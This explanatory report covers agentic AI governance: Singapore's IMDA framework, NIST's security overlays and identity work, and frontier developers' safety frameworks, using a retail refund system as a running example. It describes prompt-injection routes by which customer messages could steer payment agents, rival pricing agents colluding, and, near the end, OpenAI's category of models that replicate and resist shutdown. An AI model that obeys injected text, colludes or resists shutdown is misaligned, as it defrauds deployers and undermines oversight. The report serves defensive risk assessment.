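Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched the framework in Davos on January 22, 2026. The ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as the world's first comprehensive guide to help enterprises deploy agents responsibly. IMDA issued version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

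### Action-space and autonomy

An agent's action-space, or range of possible actions, depends mainly on its tools and its permissions to use them. An agent confined to a sandbox can't affect any other system. Others can reach the organisation's databases or outside services, and some can change data there as well as read it. Agents that operate a computer through its screen and keyboard have an especially large action-space, because they can do nearly anything a person could do on the same machine.

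Autonomy depends partly on instructions. An agent that follows a detailed procedure makes fewer decisions than one that uses its own judgement. It also depends on how closely people are involved. IMDA, citing the scale by Feng and colleagues, describes four levels of involvement:

| Level | What the person does | Example from the refund system |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | An employee approves each database search and each payment |
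| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps and can take over at any time | An employee approves every payment |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, or steps in after a failure | An employee approves refunds above $200 |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing in advance but may check afterwards | Employees audit a sample of refunds |

An agent can have a lot of autonomy but a small action-space. IMDA gives the example of a programming agent that can search and read any file without asking when it diagnoses a fault, but can't change the files or reach outside systems. A second programming agent can browse the web and edit files, but a person has to approve each step. The first agent could waste time on a wrong diagnosis, but the second could do more damage if the person started approving requests without reading them.

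### Factors that raise the risk

IMDA treats risk as a combination of impact (how severe a failure would be) and likelihood. Version 1.5 lists five factors for each. The ratings for the refund system are illustrative.

| Impact factor | What raises the impact | Risk in the refund system |
|---|---|---|
| Domain and use | Little room for error, or critical business processes that depend on the agent | High, because payments have to be correct |
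| Sensitive data | Access to personal or confidential data, especially if the agent's memory lasts between sessions | High, because the support agent sees orders and earlier complaints |
| Access to external systems | The ability to leak data to other organisations or overload their systems | Moderate, because the payment agent sends instructions to a bank |
| Scope of actions | The ability to change data as well as read it, and a wide choice of tools | High for the payment agent, low for the fraud-check agent |
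| Reversibility | Actions that are difficult to undo | High, because customers may not return overpayments |

| Likelihood factor | What raises the likelihood | Risk in the refund system |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Freedom to choose every step | Moderate, because the order of work is fixed but the support agent decides what to propose |
| Task complexity | Many steps, or difficult analysis at each step | Low for a late parcel, higher for a dispute over damage |
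| Exposure to external systems | Contact with untrusted material | High, because strangers write to the support agent |
| Outside provider | Limited view of the agent and limited control over it | Moderate, because the retailer wrote the agents but rents the model |
| System complexity | Several agents that decide together, hand work to one another or form feedback loops | Moderate, because three agents work in a simple sequence |

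IMDA provides no weights or cut-offs for combining the ratings into an overall grade, so companies have to work out their own. The drug company MSD, for example, has five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle get an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels get an architecture review and, where appropriate, testing.

The factors are more useful for finding ways to make a system safer. The retailer could delete the support agent's memory of a complaint once the case closes, which would reduce the risk to personal data. It could also hold each refund for a day so that staff have time to cancel any issued by mistake.

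IMDA also recommends "taint tracing", or mapping how untrusted data could move through a system. The retailer would start with a customer's message, follow it into the support agent's proposal, and check whether the customer's text can reach the payment agent. If it can, a customer might be able to instruct the payment agent.

### How Dayos sorted its IT tickets

The clearest example of turning such factors into permissions comes from Dayos, a Singapore company that sells software for automating office work. Dayos used its own product to build an agent for its internal IT requests. Before switching the agent on, the company scored every type of request on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. IMDA published the results as a case study:

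| Tier | Share of tickets | Severity and reversibility | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the ticket with the person who sent it |
| 2 | 30% | Moderate severity, partly reversible | Failed connections between programs, changes to accounting categories | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
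| 3 | 10% | High severity, hard to reverse | Security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

A reviewer audits a selection of Tier 1 cases every two weeks. Dayos reports that it retired its previous ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees.

This account comes from Dayos, which has a product to sell. It doesn't give figures for how often the agent put a ticket in the wrong tier or resolved one badly, or explain how the three scores combine. The tiers refer only to severity and reversibility, so the effect of the question about human review is unclear.

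Some of the classifications are also open to question. Dayos puts access requests in Tier 1 because staff can withdraw access later. But if the agent gave the wrong person access to salary records, that person could copy them well before the next audit. The employee who asks for access also confirms the agent's answer, so the confirmation is a weak check.

Refunds are at best partly reversible, so if the retailer applied the Dayos tiers strictly, an employee would have to approve all of them. At two minutes each, approving the 900 small refunds a week in the earlier example, which average $60, would take 30 hours. If the retailer also considered severity and staff time, it could reasonably put the small refunds in Tier 1 and the 80 between $200 and $1,000 in Tier 2, and have employees handle the 20 largest without the agents.

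### The four areas of action

IMDA groups its advice into four areas: assessing and limiting risks in advance, keeping people accountable, technical controls, and helping end users act responsibly.

Under the framework, an organisation that has assessed the risks should then limit them by giving each agent only the tools and data it needs, writing procedures for it to follow, and having a way to take it offline. Each agent should have its own identity, linked to a person or department, and a central catalogue should record the agent's identity and permissions. As a rule of thumb, people shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. For example, a customer support employee who can't send money shouldn't be able to set up an agent that does. The organisation then decides whether it can accept the remaining risk.

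OCBC, a Singapore bank, limits its agents mainly by how it designs their work. The agents read customers' financial documents and draft a memo on where each customer's money came from. They can't start work on their own or make decisions about a customer, and staff check the draft.

**Keeping people accountable.** IMDA suggests how to divide responsibility among senior managers, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users. It also recommends that a person approve important steps, such as high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. It names payments as an example of an irreversible action, but its description of the "agent operates, human approves" level allows smaller payments to go through without approval. The framework therefore doesn't call for employees to approve every refund, and it is consistent with the $200 limit as well as a much higher one.

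Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear. Tencent's programming agent, for example, explains a complicated command in ordinary language before asking the user to approve it. The agent can read files without approval. Permission to edit them lasts for one session, while permission for a particular command can be permanent within a project. The agent asks again if a command the user has already allowed looks suspicious.

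People tend to trust a system that has worked well before, a problem known as automation bias. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. A very short response time may mean nobody is reading the requests. If the approval system fails or no reviewer is available, the agent should not go ahead.

Under the framework's technical controls, organisations should test before deployment whether agents complete the whole task, follow company policy, use the right tools and cope with errors, and should run each test several times. Google and three Singapore government agencies ran such tests on agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one test, an agent filling in applications for social assistance included unnecessary personal details in a significant number of cases. The testers recorded its reasoning at each step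 and found that it sometimes assumed it had to include everything it was given.

IMDA recommends introducing agents gradually and monitoring them once they are in use. The Government Technology Agency (GovTech) introduced two programming agents in October 2025, starting with its own employees. It barred connections to outside tools and kept the agents away from critical systems. It is now extending access to other government agencies, with contractors to follow.

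The control closest to the retailer's needs comes from Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong that uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the total transfer at base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks any payment outside the limits. The retailer expects to pay about $54,000 a week in small refunds, so it could set a weekly cap of $60,000. This would limit the losses from a bad model update, but it could also hold up legitimate refunds after Christmas, and it would not stop a single $450 claim from being split into three.

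**Helping end users.** Customers should know they are dealing with an agent, what it can do, and which person to contact if something goes wrong. Employees who work with agents need training in how the agents fail. IMDA also warns that staff may lose basic skills when agents take over routine work. A retailer would struggle to shut down its agents if its employees had forgotten how to process refunds by hand.

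### What version 1.5 changed

The framework grew from 27 pages to 53 between January and May. Version 1.0 included only a request for case studies, and the 15 added since then account for much of the increase. Most are companies' descriptions of their own systems. Some give figures for time or money saved, but none gives an error rate. They are helpful examples of what an organisation can do, but weak evidence that these measures work.

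| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks from several agents | Cascading errors and unpredictable outcomes | Adds agent sprawl, collaborative failures and emergent behaviour |
| Likelihood factors | Autonomy, task complexity, exposure to external systems | Adds outside providers and system complexity |
| Choice of controls | A list of sample controls | Adds advice on when to use fixed rules, and controls for messages between agents |
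| Human oversight | Regular audits | Adds measures such as override rates and response times |
| Changes to the system | Continued testing after deployment | Adds triggers for a review and levels of review |

Agent sprawl occurs when an organisation creates agents faster than it can track them. The retailer might, for instance, forget about an agent that was set up for an old sales promotion and can still issue vouchers. Collaborative failures are the miscoordination, conflict and collusion that Hammond and colleagues described. Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that testing each agent alone would not predict.

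IMDA had already recommended in version 1.0 that organisations test agents individually and together, but the longer list of risks gives testers a better idea of what to look for. The new likelihood factors also matter to the retailer, which could have worked through every risk factor in version 1.0 without noting that it had three agents or that another company hosted the model.

IMDA became more cautious in some places. In version 1.5 it dropped the statement that using several agents "can sometimes improve performance" and added a security benefit, that each agent can have its own narrow permissions. This fits the evidence better, because results varied widely in the comparison by Kim and colleagues. IMDA also added that researchers are still studying whether multi-agent systems pose different kinds of risk. In a footnote to version 1.0, it had cited a World Economic Forum report as highlighting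 "a new class of failure modes". The revised framework therefore treats interaction as a reason for closer assessment but leaves open whether multi-agent systems need their own category.

For higher-risk actions, IMDA prefers rules that software enforces over instructions in a prompt. If an agent must never use a certain tool, the organisation should block the tool. If steps must happen in a certain order, programmers should build that order into the software. A model-based safeguard can work better where the risk is hard to define, as with harmful content. The retailer could therefore enforce its $200 limit per claim in the payment software and use a model to look for customer messages that seem intended to manipulate the support agent.

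For multi-agent systems, IMDA recommends that agents exchange structured messages instead of free text, and that organisations limit the memory agents share. The support agent might then send the payment agent only an order number, an amount and a reason code, which would give a customer far less opportunity to get an instruction through to the payment agent.

The section on change management lists four kinds of trigger for a review: technical changes, business changes, poor performance and new regulations. A critical change that affects high-stakes decisions may need an immediate new risk assessment. IMDA allows a lighter review for small prompt edits. That seems too relaxed for some systems, given how much the wording of instructions affected prices in the experiments by Fish and colleagues. The retailer would be wise to rerun its 500 test complaints even after a small edit to the support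 agent's prompt.

### From capabilities to controls

For a fuller list of controls, IMDA refers readers to GovTech's framework, which links agents' capabilities to risks and controls. Its developers drew on feedback from the digital ministry and the Cyber Security Agency, and first published it online in July 2025 as *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025). They started from capabilities because a list of individual tools would soon be out of date.

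Khoo and colleagues group these capabilities into thinking skills such as planning, interaction with people and other systems, and operations such as managing files. They also consider the parts of each agent and the design of the whole system. A team applies the framework in five steps:

1. List the system's capabilities, parts and design.
2. Look up the risks that go with them in a central register.
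3. Score each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood.
4. Set aside risks below the organisation's thresholds.
5. Adopt the controls that the register links to the remaining risks.

Some controls are mandatory, the team can adapt others, and some are recommended for high-risk systems. Each risk in the register must have a cause and a harmful result. For the refund system, one entry might read "a customer's message tricks the agents into paying a false claim". Here the capability is making business transactions, the cause is outside manipulation, and the result is fraud.

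Khoo and colleagues work through two hypothetical systems. The first searches the web and writes research reports. It has 38 possible risks, of which 10 pass the thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and these lead to 17 controls. The second builds simple web applications for people who can't program. It has 48 possible risks, and 25 pass, partly because the system can do more and partly because its owner chose a lower likelihood threshold of 3.

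This gives a developer much clearer instructions than IMDA's list of factors, and a central team can check the answers. But the thresholds can hide important risks. In these examples, a risk must pass both thresholds, so a catastrophic failure scored 5 for impact and 2 for likelihood would be excluded. The retailer could also underestimate a risk by scoring one refund at a time. A wrong payment of $150 might score only 2 for impact, while the same error across a week's small refunds could cost tens of thousands of dollars.

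Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that some risk will remain after all the controls are in place, including risks from combining two or more capabilities and from safeguards that fail against new kinds of attack. They leave it to future work to develop methods for testing the register's risks and controls against evidence.

### Criticisms and agents from other organisations

Chmura (2026), in *Agentic AI*, reviewed version 1.0 of the framework shortly after its launch. She argues that its safeguards rely on organisations correctly identifying high-risk actions. She adds that staff may approve many actions without checking them closely, and that managers may gradually loosen controls to save time and money.

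The measures of override rates and response times in version 1.5 partly address the point about careless approval but don't help much with the others. A retailer that wrongly treats small refunds as harmless will have no approvals to measure, and a manager who wants faster refunds can raise the approval limit and still follow the framework.

Chmura also objects that the framework leaves risks beyond a single organisation unaddressed. Her main example is groups of coordinated agents that join online communities and create a false impression of public agreement. A framework for companies deploying agents could do little about people who deliberately run such groups.

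A related problem could arise in ordinary commerce if shoppers start using their own AI agents to request refunds. A popular shopping agent might learn which complaints lead the retailer's support agent to offer the most money, and use them for thousands of customers. The retailer couldn't inspect the shopping agent, limit its tools or add it to a central catalogue.

In version 1.5, IMDA acknowledges that outcomes become harder to test and predict when agents cross organisational boundaries, especially if an organisation can't examine the other systems. Some of its advice still applies. For example, the retailer can treat every message from a shopping agent as untrusted and enforce its refund limits in its own software. But IMDA gives no method for testing two companies' agents together and doesn't address who should pay if their interaction causes a loss. It also mentions that rival firms'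 pricing agents might settle on high prices, but suggests no specific control.

Identity is another gap. Before paying, the retailer would want to know which customer a shopping agent represents and what that customer has authorised. IMDA explains that current login systems are usually built for one person with fixed permissions, so they work poorly for an agent that acts for several people or creates other agents to do part of the work. In November 2026, Singapore's Parliament debated a motion on a national digital identity infrastructure. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reported that the government was working with industry, regulators and international partners on safeguards and standards for agents.

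The government is also reconsidering how far to rely on existing guidance. In October, the digital ministry maintained that existing guidelines apply to the risks of agents (Tan, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, 2026). But Teo said the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026).

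A week later, IMDA released the testing guide for agents that the government had promised in January. Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* describes a four-step process that includes identifying risks and designing tests. The tests cover the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, 2026). IMDA also announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms (AsiaOne, *No single safeguard is sufficient*, 2026). An accredited firm could test how the retailer's support agent responds to an imitation shopping agent, but to test it with the real one, the firm would need the cooperation of the company that runs the shopping agent.

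## NIST's separate categories for single agents and multi-agent systems

Singapore's framework lists the use of several agents as one of ten factors that affect risk. NIST plans to go further and give multi-agent systems their own category in its control overlay project, which adapts the SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls to AI. NIST (2025) announced the project in August with a concept paper and a Slack channel where anyone interested could help develop the overlays.

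By early December 2026, NIST had not posted a draft overlay for single agents or for multi-agent systems. Its most detailed work so far is an outline for predictive AI, which gives a fair idea of what the agent overlays may look like.

### The five use cases

NIST proposes an overlay for each of five use cases. By early December its project page offered the following:

| Use case | Example | Published so far |
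|---|---|---|
| Generative assistants | Employees use a language model to write summaries or analyse data | Concept paper |
| Predictive AI | A model predicts when machines will fail, or screens job applications | Concept paper and annotated outline |
| Single agent | An "enterprise copilot" creates calendar entries for an employee | Concept paper |
| Multi-agent system | Several agents coordinate their work | Concept paper |
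| AI developers | A company protects its training data and model weights | Concept paper |

ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Special Publication for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* highlights the copilot from the concept paper. The copilot counts as an agent because it can change someone's calendar.

NIST treats hosting as a variation within a use case. The NIST slides *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) split the generative use case into models on an organisation's own computers and models on a supplier's. NIST's predictive AI examples also cover both arrangements. A retailer that rents its model would therefore look for hosting advice in the overlay for its type of system.

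Digital Health Insights noted that the concept paper left open which overlay would come first and how NIST would handle fast-changing technologies such as multi-agent systems. NIST has since settled the order, with predictive AI first and agents last. It planned to publish drafts of an overview and the predictive AI overlay by the end of June 2026, but neither is on the project page.

The project covers only security. NIST wants the overlays to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, which means keeping it secret, correct and accessible. Much of the research on multi-agent systems concerns failures that involve no attacker, such as agents misunderstanding each other, and these failures fit less easily within the project's scope.

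### How NIST builds an overlay

Pillitteri and Vassilev describe four steps. An organisation identifies its use case, assesses the security risks, selects and adjusts controls to manage them, and then looks for gaps between those controls and the ones it already has.

In its January 2026 outline for predictive AI, for example, NIST (2026) matches attacks from its published taxonomy of attacks on AI to controls in SP 800-53. It then marks the controls that an organisation should already have and adjusts the selected controls for predictive AI.

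The outline assumes that an organisation already has all the controls in NIST's "moderate" baseline in place. US government standards rate systems as low, moderate or high according to how much harm a security failure would cause, and NIST publishes a starting set of controls for each rating. A federal agency may well have the whole moderate set in place, but a small retailer probably doesn't, and would have a lot of work to do before the overlay was much use to it. NIST asked for comments on this assumption and intends to revisit it.

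Each control has an entry with the same parts. The table shows NIST's entry for least privilege, the rule that everyone gets only the access they need, next to an illustrative version for the refund system:

| Part of the entry | NIST's version for predictive AI | Possible version for the refund system |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AC-06, Least Privilege | The same |
| In the moderate baseline? | Yes | Yes |
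| When it applies | Throughout the system's life | The same |
| Assumption | The organisation may already manage access centrally | The retailer's access software can register agents as well as employees |
| Guidance | Give people, services, models and agents the minimum access, and consider a separate identity for each service | Only the payment agent can send money, and the fraud-check agent can read customer histories but not change them |
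| Related attacks | Reference numbers from NIST's taxonomy | Reference numbers for attacks on agents |

The catalogue requires vulnerability scanning but doesn't specify how often, and NIST also suggests a schedule for this. For predictive AI, it suggests scanning when the system goes into use, after significant changes to the model, and at intervals based on risk. The retailer could scan after significant model changes only if the company hosting its model told it about them.

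Under another control, CM-04, an organisation analyses the likely impact of a change before making it. NIST warns that even minor configuration changes can significantly alter how a predictive model behaves. This is stricter than IMDA's advice on small prompt edits.

The outline works through 11 controls as examples and names 48 more that NIST may include. Six of the 11 go beyond the moderate baseline. NIST doesn't change the wording of any of the 11 requirements. It sets a value for one, and for the other ten it only explains how the control applies to predictive AI. If NIST takes the same approach with agents, most of the agent overlay will consist of existing controls with new explanations.

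Some of the explanations depend on a supplier's cooperation. For example, NIST assumes that developers use consistent methods to analyse threats, whether they work for the organisation or an outside vendor. A retailer that uses a hosted model cannot check this itself.

### What coordination adds

NIST defines single agents and multi-agent systems in nearly the same words. It describes both as able to make decisions and take action with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals, and to understand context, reason, plan, adapt and execute tasks. It says a multi-agent system can also "coordinate actions", with its agents working "in concert" and "cooperatively".

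Most of the security work is therefore the same for both. A single refund agent needs limited access, good records and a way to stop it, and so do three. Coordination adds messages between agents, and results that no one agent produced by itself. NIST hasn't published controls for these, but several of the controls it is considering for predictive AI could be extended to cover them:

| Control | With one agent | What several agents add |
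|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-06) | Limit what the agent can reach | Check what the agents could do by combining their access |
| Session authenticity (SC-23) | Confirm that the agent is connected to the real order database | Confirm that a fraud clearance came from the fraud-check agent |
| Input validation (SI-10) | Check messages and files from customers | Check messages from other agents too |
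| Event logging (AU-02) | Record each use of a tool | Link the records, so that staff can follow one refund through all three agents |
| Fail-safe procedures (SI-17) | Stop the agent and pass its cases to an employee | Also stop work that it has already handed to other agents |

Every row extends a control that a single agent needs, which supports a supplement on coordination more than a separate overlay. NIST may be reaching the same view, because it lists two use cases but plans to cover both in one volume, NISTIR 8605D.

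The word "cooperatively" causes a different problem, because it excludes agents that affect one another without cooperating. Two employees' copilots might keep cancelling each other's bookings for the same meeting room. Since the copilots aren't cooperating, they are two single agents under NIST's definition, and neither employee would have a reason to test them together. The definition would also leave out the rival pricing agents in the experiments by Fish and colleagues, and a shopper's agent bargaining with a retailer's support agent. A definition based on whether agents affect one another would include all three cases.

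Starting from a list of attacks also has limits. If an attacker tricks the support agent into splitting a $450 claim into three payments, a security overlay should help. But the agent might also split the claim without any attack, because that closes the complaint fastest, and the retailer would lose the same $450.

### What companies asked NIST to do

In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, asked the public how to secure agent systems. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarises more than 80 substantive replies. The most common request was for NIST to add overlays or profiles for agents to its existing frameworks instead of writing a new one. Amazon, Microsoft and Hitachi took this position.

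Many respondents saw agents as fundamentally different from chatbots and ordinary software because agents are less predictable, remember earlier work, and take many steps on someone else's authority at machine speed. Boston Consulting Group's reply emphasized what a system is allowed to do, whereas security teams had previously worried about what a model might write.

Several other requests would affect the refund system:

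- **A safeguard outside the model.** Respondents including Perplexity and CrowdStrike wanted at least one fixed rule that software enforces. Others cited research in which attackers who adapted their methods got past models' defences more than 90% of the time. A refund limit in the payment software would meet this request.
- **Oversight that rises with the stakes.** Docusign gave the example of an agent that renews a $1 million contract without any checkpoint.
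- **Better definitions of an incident.** Anthropic and Microsoft said existing federal definitions don't fit an agent that causes harm while using access it legitimately has. A support agent that overpays customers would be such a case.
- **Tests of reliability.** Researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs systems that work between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time, well above what agents then achieved. At 99.9%, the retailer would still get about one of its 1,000 weekly refunds wrong.

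None of the ten main points in Wallsten and Oh Lam's summary is about separating single agents from multi-agent systems. The replies therefore strongly support NIST treating agents as a category, but offer much less support for dividing it in two.

The respondents also have their own interests. Companies that sell identity software asked for agents to have verifiable identities, and a company that runs agents in virtual machines recommended virtual machines. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that whichever identity design NIST adopts could become the default, which would give the firm behind it a lasting advantage. The App Association, which represents small developers, asked NIST not to assume that everyone has the resources of a very large company.

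### The standards initiative and critical infrastructure

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. The law firm Pillsbury describes the aim as industry-led standards and open protocols for agents, and expects work on security, identity, testing and interoperability (whether agents from different companies can work together). Interoperability standards could eventually give a retailer dealing with a shopper's agent a reliable way to learn whom the agent represents. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also planned listening sessions for April on barriers to using AI in finance, health care and education.

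In April NIST published a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water services. NIST uses concept notes to start a discussion before it writes the profile.

### Identity and permissions

NIST's work on identity is further along. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project there on how an organisation can identify its agents, decide what each may do and trace each action back to a person.

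NIST asked the public how to give an agent the minimum access when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, and whether an agent's permissions should change automatically when it gets a new tool. It also asked how to protect sensitive information that an agent pieces together from several sources, when its user may be entitled to see each source but not the combination.

The project covers systems that gather information and may act on it, but not language models that work alone or only search documents before answering. It doesn't treat multi-agent systems separately. The first phase also excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, so it won't help the retailer decide whether to trust a shopper's agent.

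Galluzzo (2026) said in a November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, that the paper had drawn more than 600 formal responses. The demonstration project was still being planned then.

The first of two blog posts from this work, NIST's *Back to the Future*, appeared in August and describes old security mistakes that companies are repeating with agents. People share their passwords with agents, so it's unclear from the records whether the person or the agent acted. Developers also give agents keys that work for months and allow far more access than the task requires, and anyone who steals such a key can use it.

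Like IMDA, NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity, and it adds that the agent's credentials should last only as long as the task. Existing standards, including OAuth 2.0, support much of this. OAuth 2.0 lets one program use another on a person's behalf without that person's password.

The post's most useful advice for multi-agent systems is that an agent handing work to another should pass on no more authority than it has, and preferably less. NIST points to an emerging specification, Transaction Tokens, that is meant to carry information about this authority along a chain of people and agents. In the refund system, the support agent could pass on permission to refund one order up to a stated amount, and the payment software would reject anything else.

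NIST compares careless approval of agents' requests to a known weakness in logins, where attackers send so many requests that the account's owner eventually approves one. The retailer would do better to require approval for a few large refunds than for every database search.

A reader commenting under the post pointed out that the work as a whole can still drift from what the person intended, even when every identity is known and every authorisation is valid. Three payments of $150 on one claim would be an example, because each could be validly authorised.

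The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, had said in its reply to CAISI that people and agents expect fine-grained results from identity systems that are still maturing. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued NIST's series with principles for designing such systems.

### The draft taxonomy of attacks

On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft update of its taxonomy of attacks on AI, with a focus on agentic systems. The draft classifies attacks by the type of machine learning involved, the stage of the system's life at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Comments are open until December 18.

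The draft has one index for attacks on AI in general and a new one for attacks on agentic systems. Each control in the January outline cites attacks by their reference numbers, so the people writing the agent overlay can use the new index to link a control to a specific attack on agents. They would still need another source for unintentional failures.

### From "AI" to "SI"

An executive order of September 29, 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", requires federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". On October 20, NIST renamed Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) as Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). The five use cases stayed the same apart from the new term.

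NIST has not altered documents it issued before the change, so both the old and new terms are in use. The January outline is about predictive AI, while the project page that links to it lists "Predictive SI". The attack taxonomy's number has also changed, from AI 100-2 for the 2025 edition to SP 2400-102 for the new draft. At the end of September, NIST said on the page for its main computing laboratory's programme that it was still updating its communications.

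For a company outside the government, the main effect is on searches and paperwork. Someone looking for NIST's advice on agents should try both terms. A contract that requires a supplier to follow a NIST document should give the document's number and date as well as its title.

### Sorting the refund system

The refund system fits the multi-agent use case, because three agents pass work to one another to settle a claim. Small changes to its design would move it:

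| Version of the system | Closest use case |
|---|---|
| A chatbot explains the returns policy | Generative assistant |
| A model scores claims for fraud, and an employee decides | Predictive AI |
| One agent reads the complaint, checks it and pays | Single agent |
| Three agents propose, check and pay | Multi-agent system |

The company that trained the hosted model would use the overlay for developers. The retailer might also want more than one overlay, since its fraud-check agent sorts claims much as a predictive model would. NIST expects organisations to combine overlays if they use several types of AI.

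The refund system resembles a fixed workflow, so an assessor could still disagree about the last row and argue that the software does the coordinating. NIST's short definitions don't settle the point. If the overlay for multi-agent systems requires much more work, some companies would have a reason to describe their agents this way.

### What an organisation can use today

The full SP 800-53 catalogue and NIST's general AI framework are both available now. NIST says the two kinds of guidance can be used together and that the overlays are optional. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens, the digital passes that programs use to access other systems. The retailer could apply these guidelines to its payment agent straight away.

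It could also write an overlay itself. Pillitteri and Vassilev say that any interested group can, so a trade association could write one for all its members. The retailer would follow their four steps:

1. **Use case:** three agents pay refunds, using a hosted model.
2. **Risks:** a customer's message could trick the support agent, or a forged message could make the payment agent believe that a claim had passed the fraud check.
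3. **Controls:** least privilege, session authenticity, input validation, logging and fail-safe procedures, adjusted for several agents.
4. **Gaps:** employees have their own accounts, but all three agents share one access key that never expires.

Giving each agent its own short-lived credentials would close that gap and let the payment software reject requests that didn't come through the fraud check. A small retailer that hasn't implemented the moderate baseline could start with just the payment agent, where a mistake or theft would cost the most. It should also add the $450 claim to its list of risks by hand.

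## Frontier developers' own safety frameworks

Before releasing a model, a developer can't know every tool that customers will connect to it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore write their safety frameworks mainly around what a model can do. Deployers know far more about how they will use a model, and Singapore's framework includes questions for them about permissions, autonomy and the harm a mistake could cause.

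The developers also concentrate on much larger harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The retailer in the running example pays about $120,000 a week in refunds, or about $6 million a year, so its losses would fall far below that economic threshold even if every refund were wrong.

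OpenAI tracks a capability only if the resulting harm is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm is net new if nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. Overpaid refunds are not severe enough to qualify, and they are not net new because shops overpaid customers long before they had agents. Anthropic has a similar focus and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026).

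### Thresholds for cyber ability and AI research

OpenAI has two capability thresholds in each area it tracks, High and Critical. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels. Both companies have thresholds for cyberattacks and for AI research:

| Threshold | Operative wording | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber, High | "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", or automating the discovery and use of software flaws | Safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use |
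| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | "A tool-augmented model can identify and develop functional zero-day exploits" in many well-protected critical systems without human help | "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, AI research, High | Equivalent to giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, AI research, Critical | "fully automated AI R&D" | The same halt as for Critical cyber ability |
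| Google, cyber | "Provides sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add harm on a severe scale | Stronger security, and a safety case before outside release |
| Google, AI research, acceleration | "Has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress well above historical rates | Higher security, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
| Google, AI research, automation | "Can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI, at similar cost | The highest security level in the framework, and a safety case |

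A zero-day exploit is an attack on a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Tools are part of OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber ability. In September 2026 the company rated a model, Astra, Critical for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that "with the right tools and access" Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting the document two weeks before the designation, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

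Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling in the pace of progress. The policy's wording, quoted in a change log (Anthropic, 2026), was "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. The two could differ a good deal, because researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

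The log also covers thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but, surprisingly, none for cyber ability, which is prominent in the other two frameworks.

### Autonomy as a capability

The Knight scale grades autonomy by the user's role, while frontier developers ask whether a model could act for a long time, or against its developer's wishes, if nobody stopped it.

OpenAI used to track "Model Autonomy" as a single category. In 2025 it split the category in three and kept only AI self-improvement among the capabilities that have thresholds. It moved the other two to a list of "Research Categories", which it is still learning to measure:

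- **Long-range Autonomy:** the ability to "execute a long-horizon sequence of actions", such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.
- **Autonomous Replication and Adaptation:** the ability to "survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources" and commit crimes that together cause severe harm.

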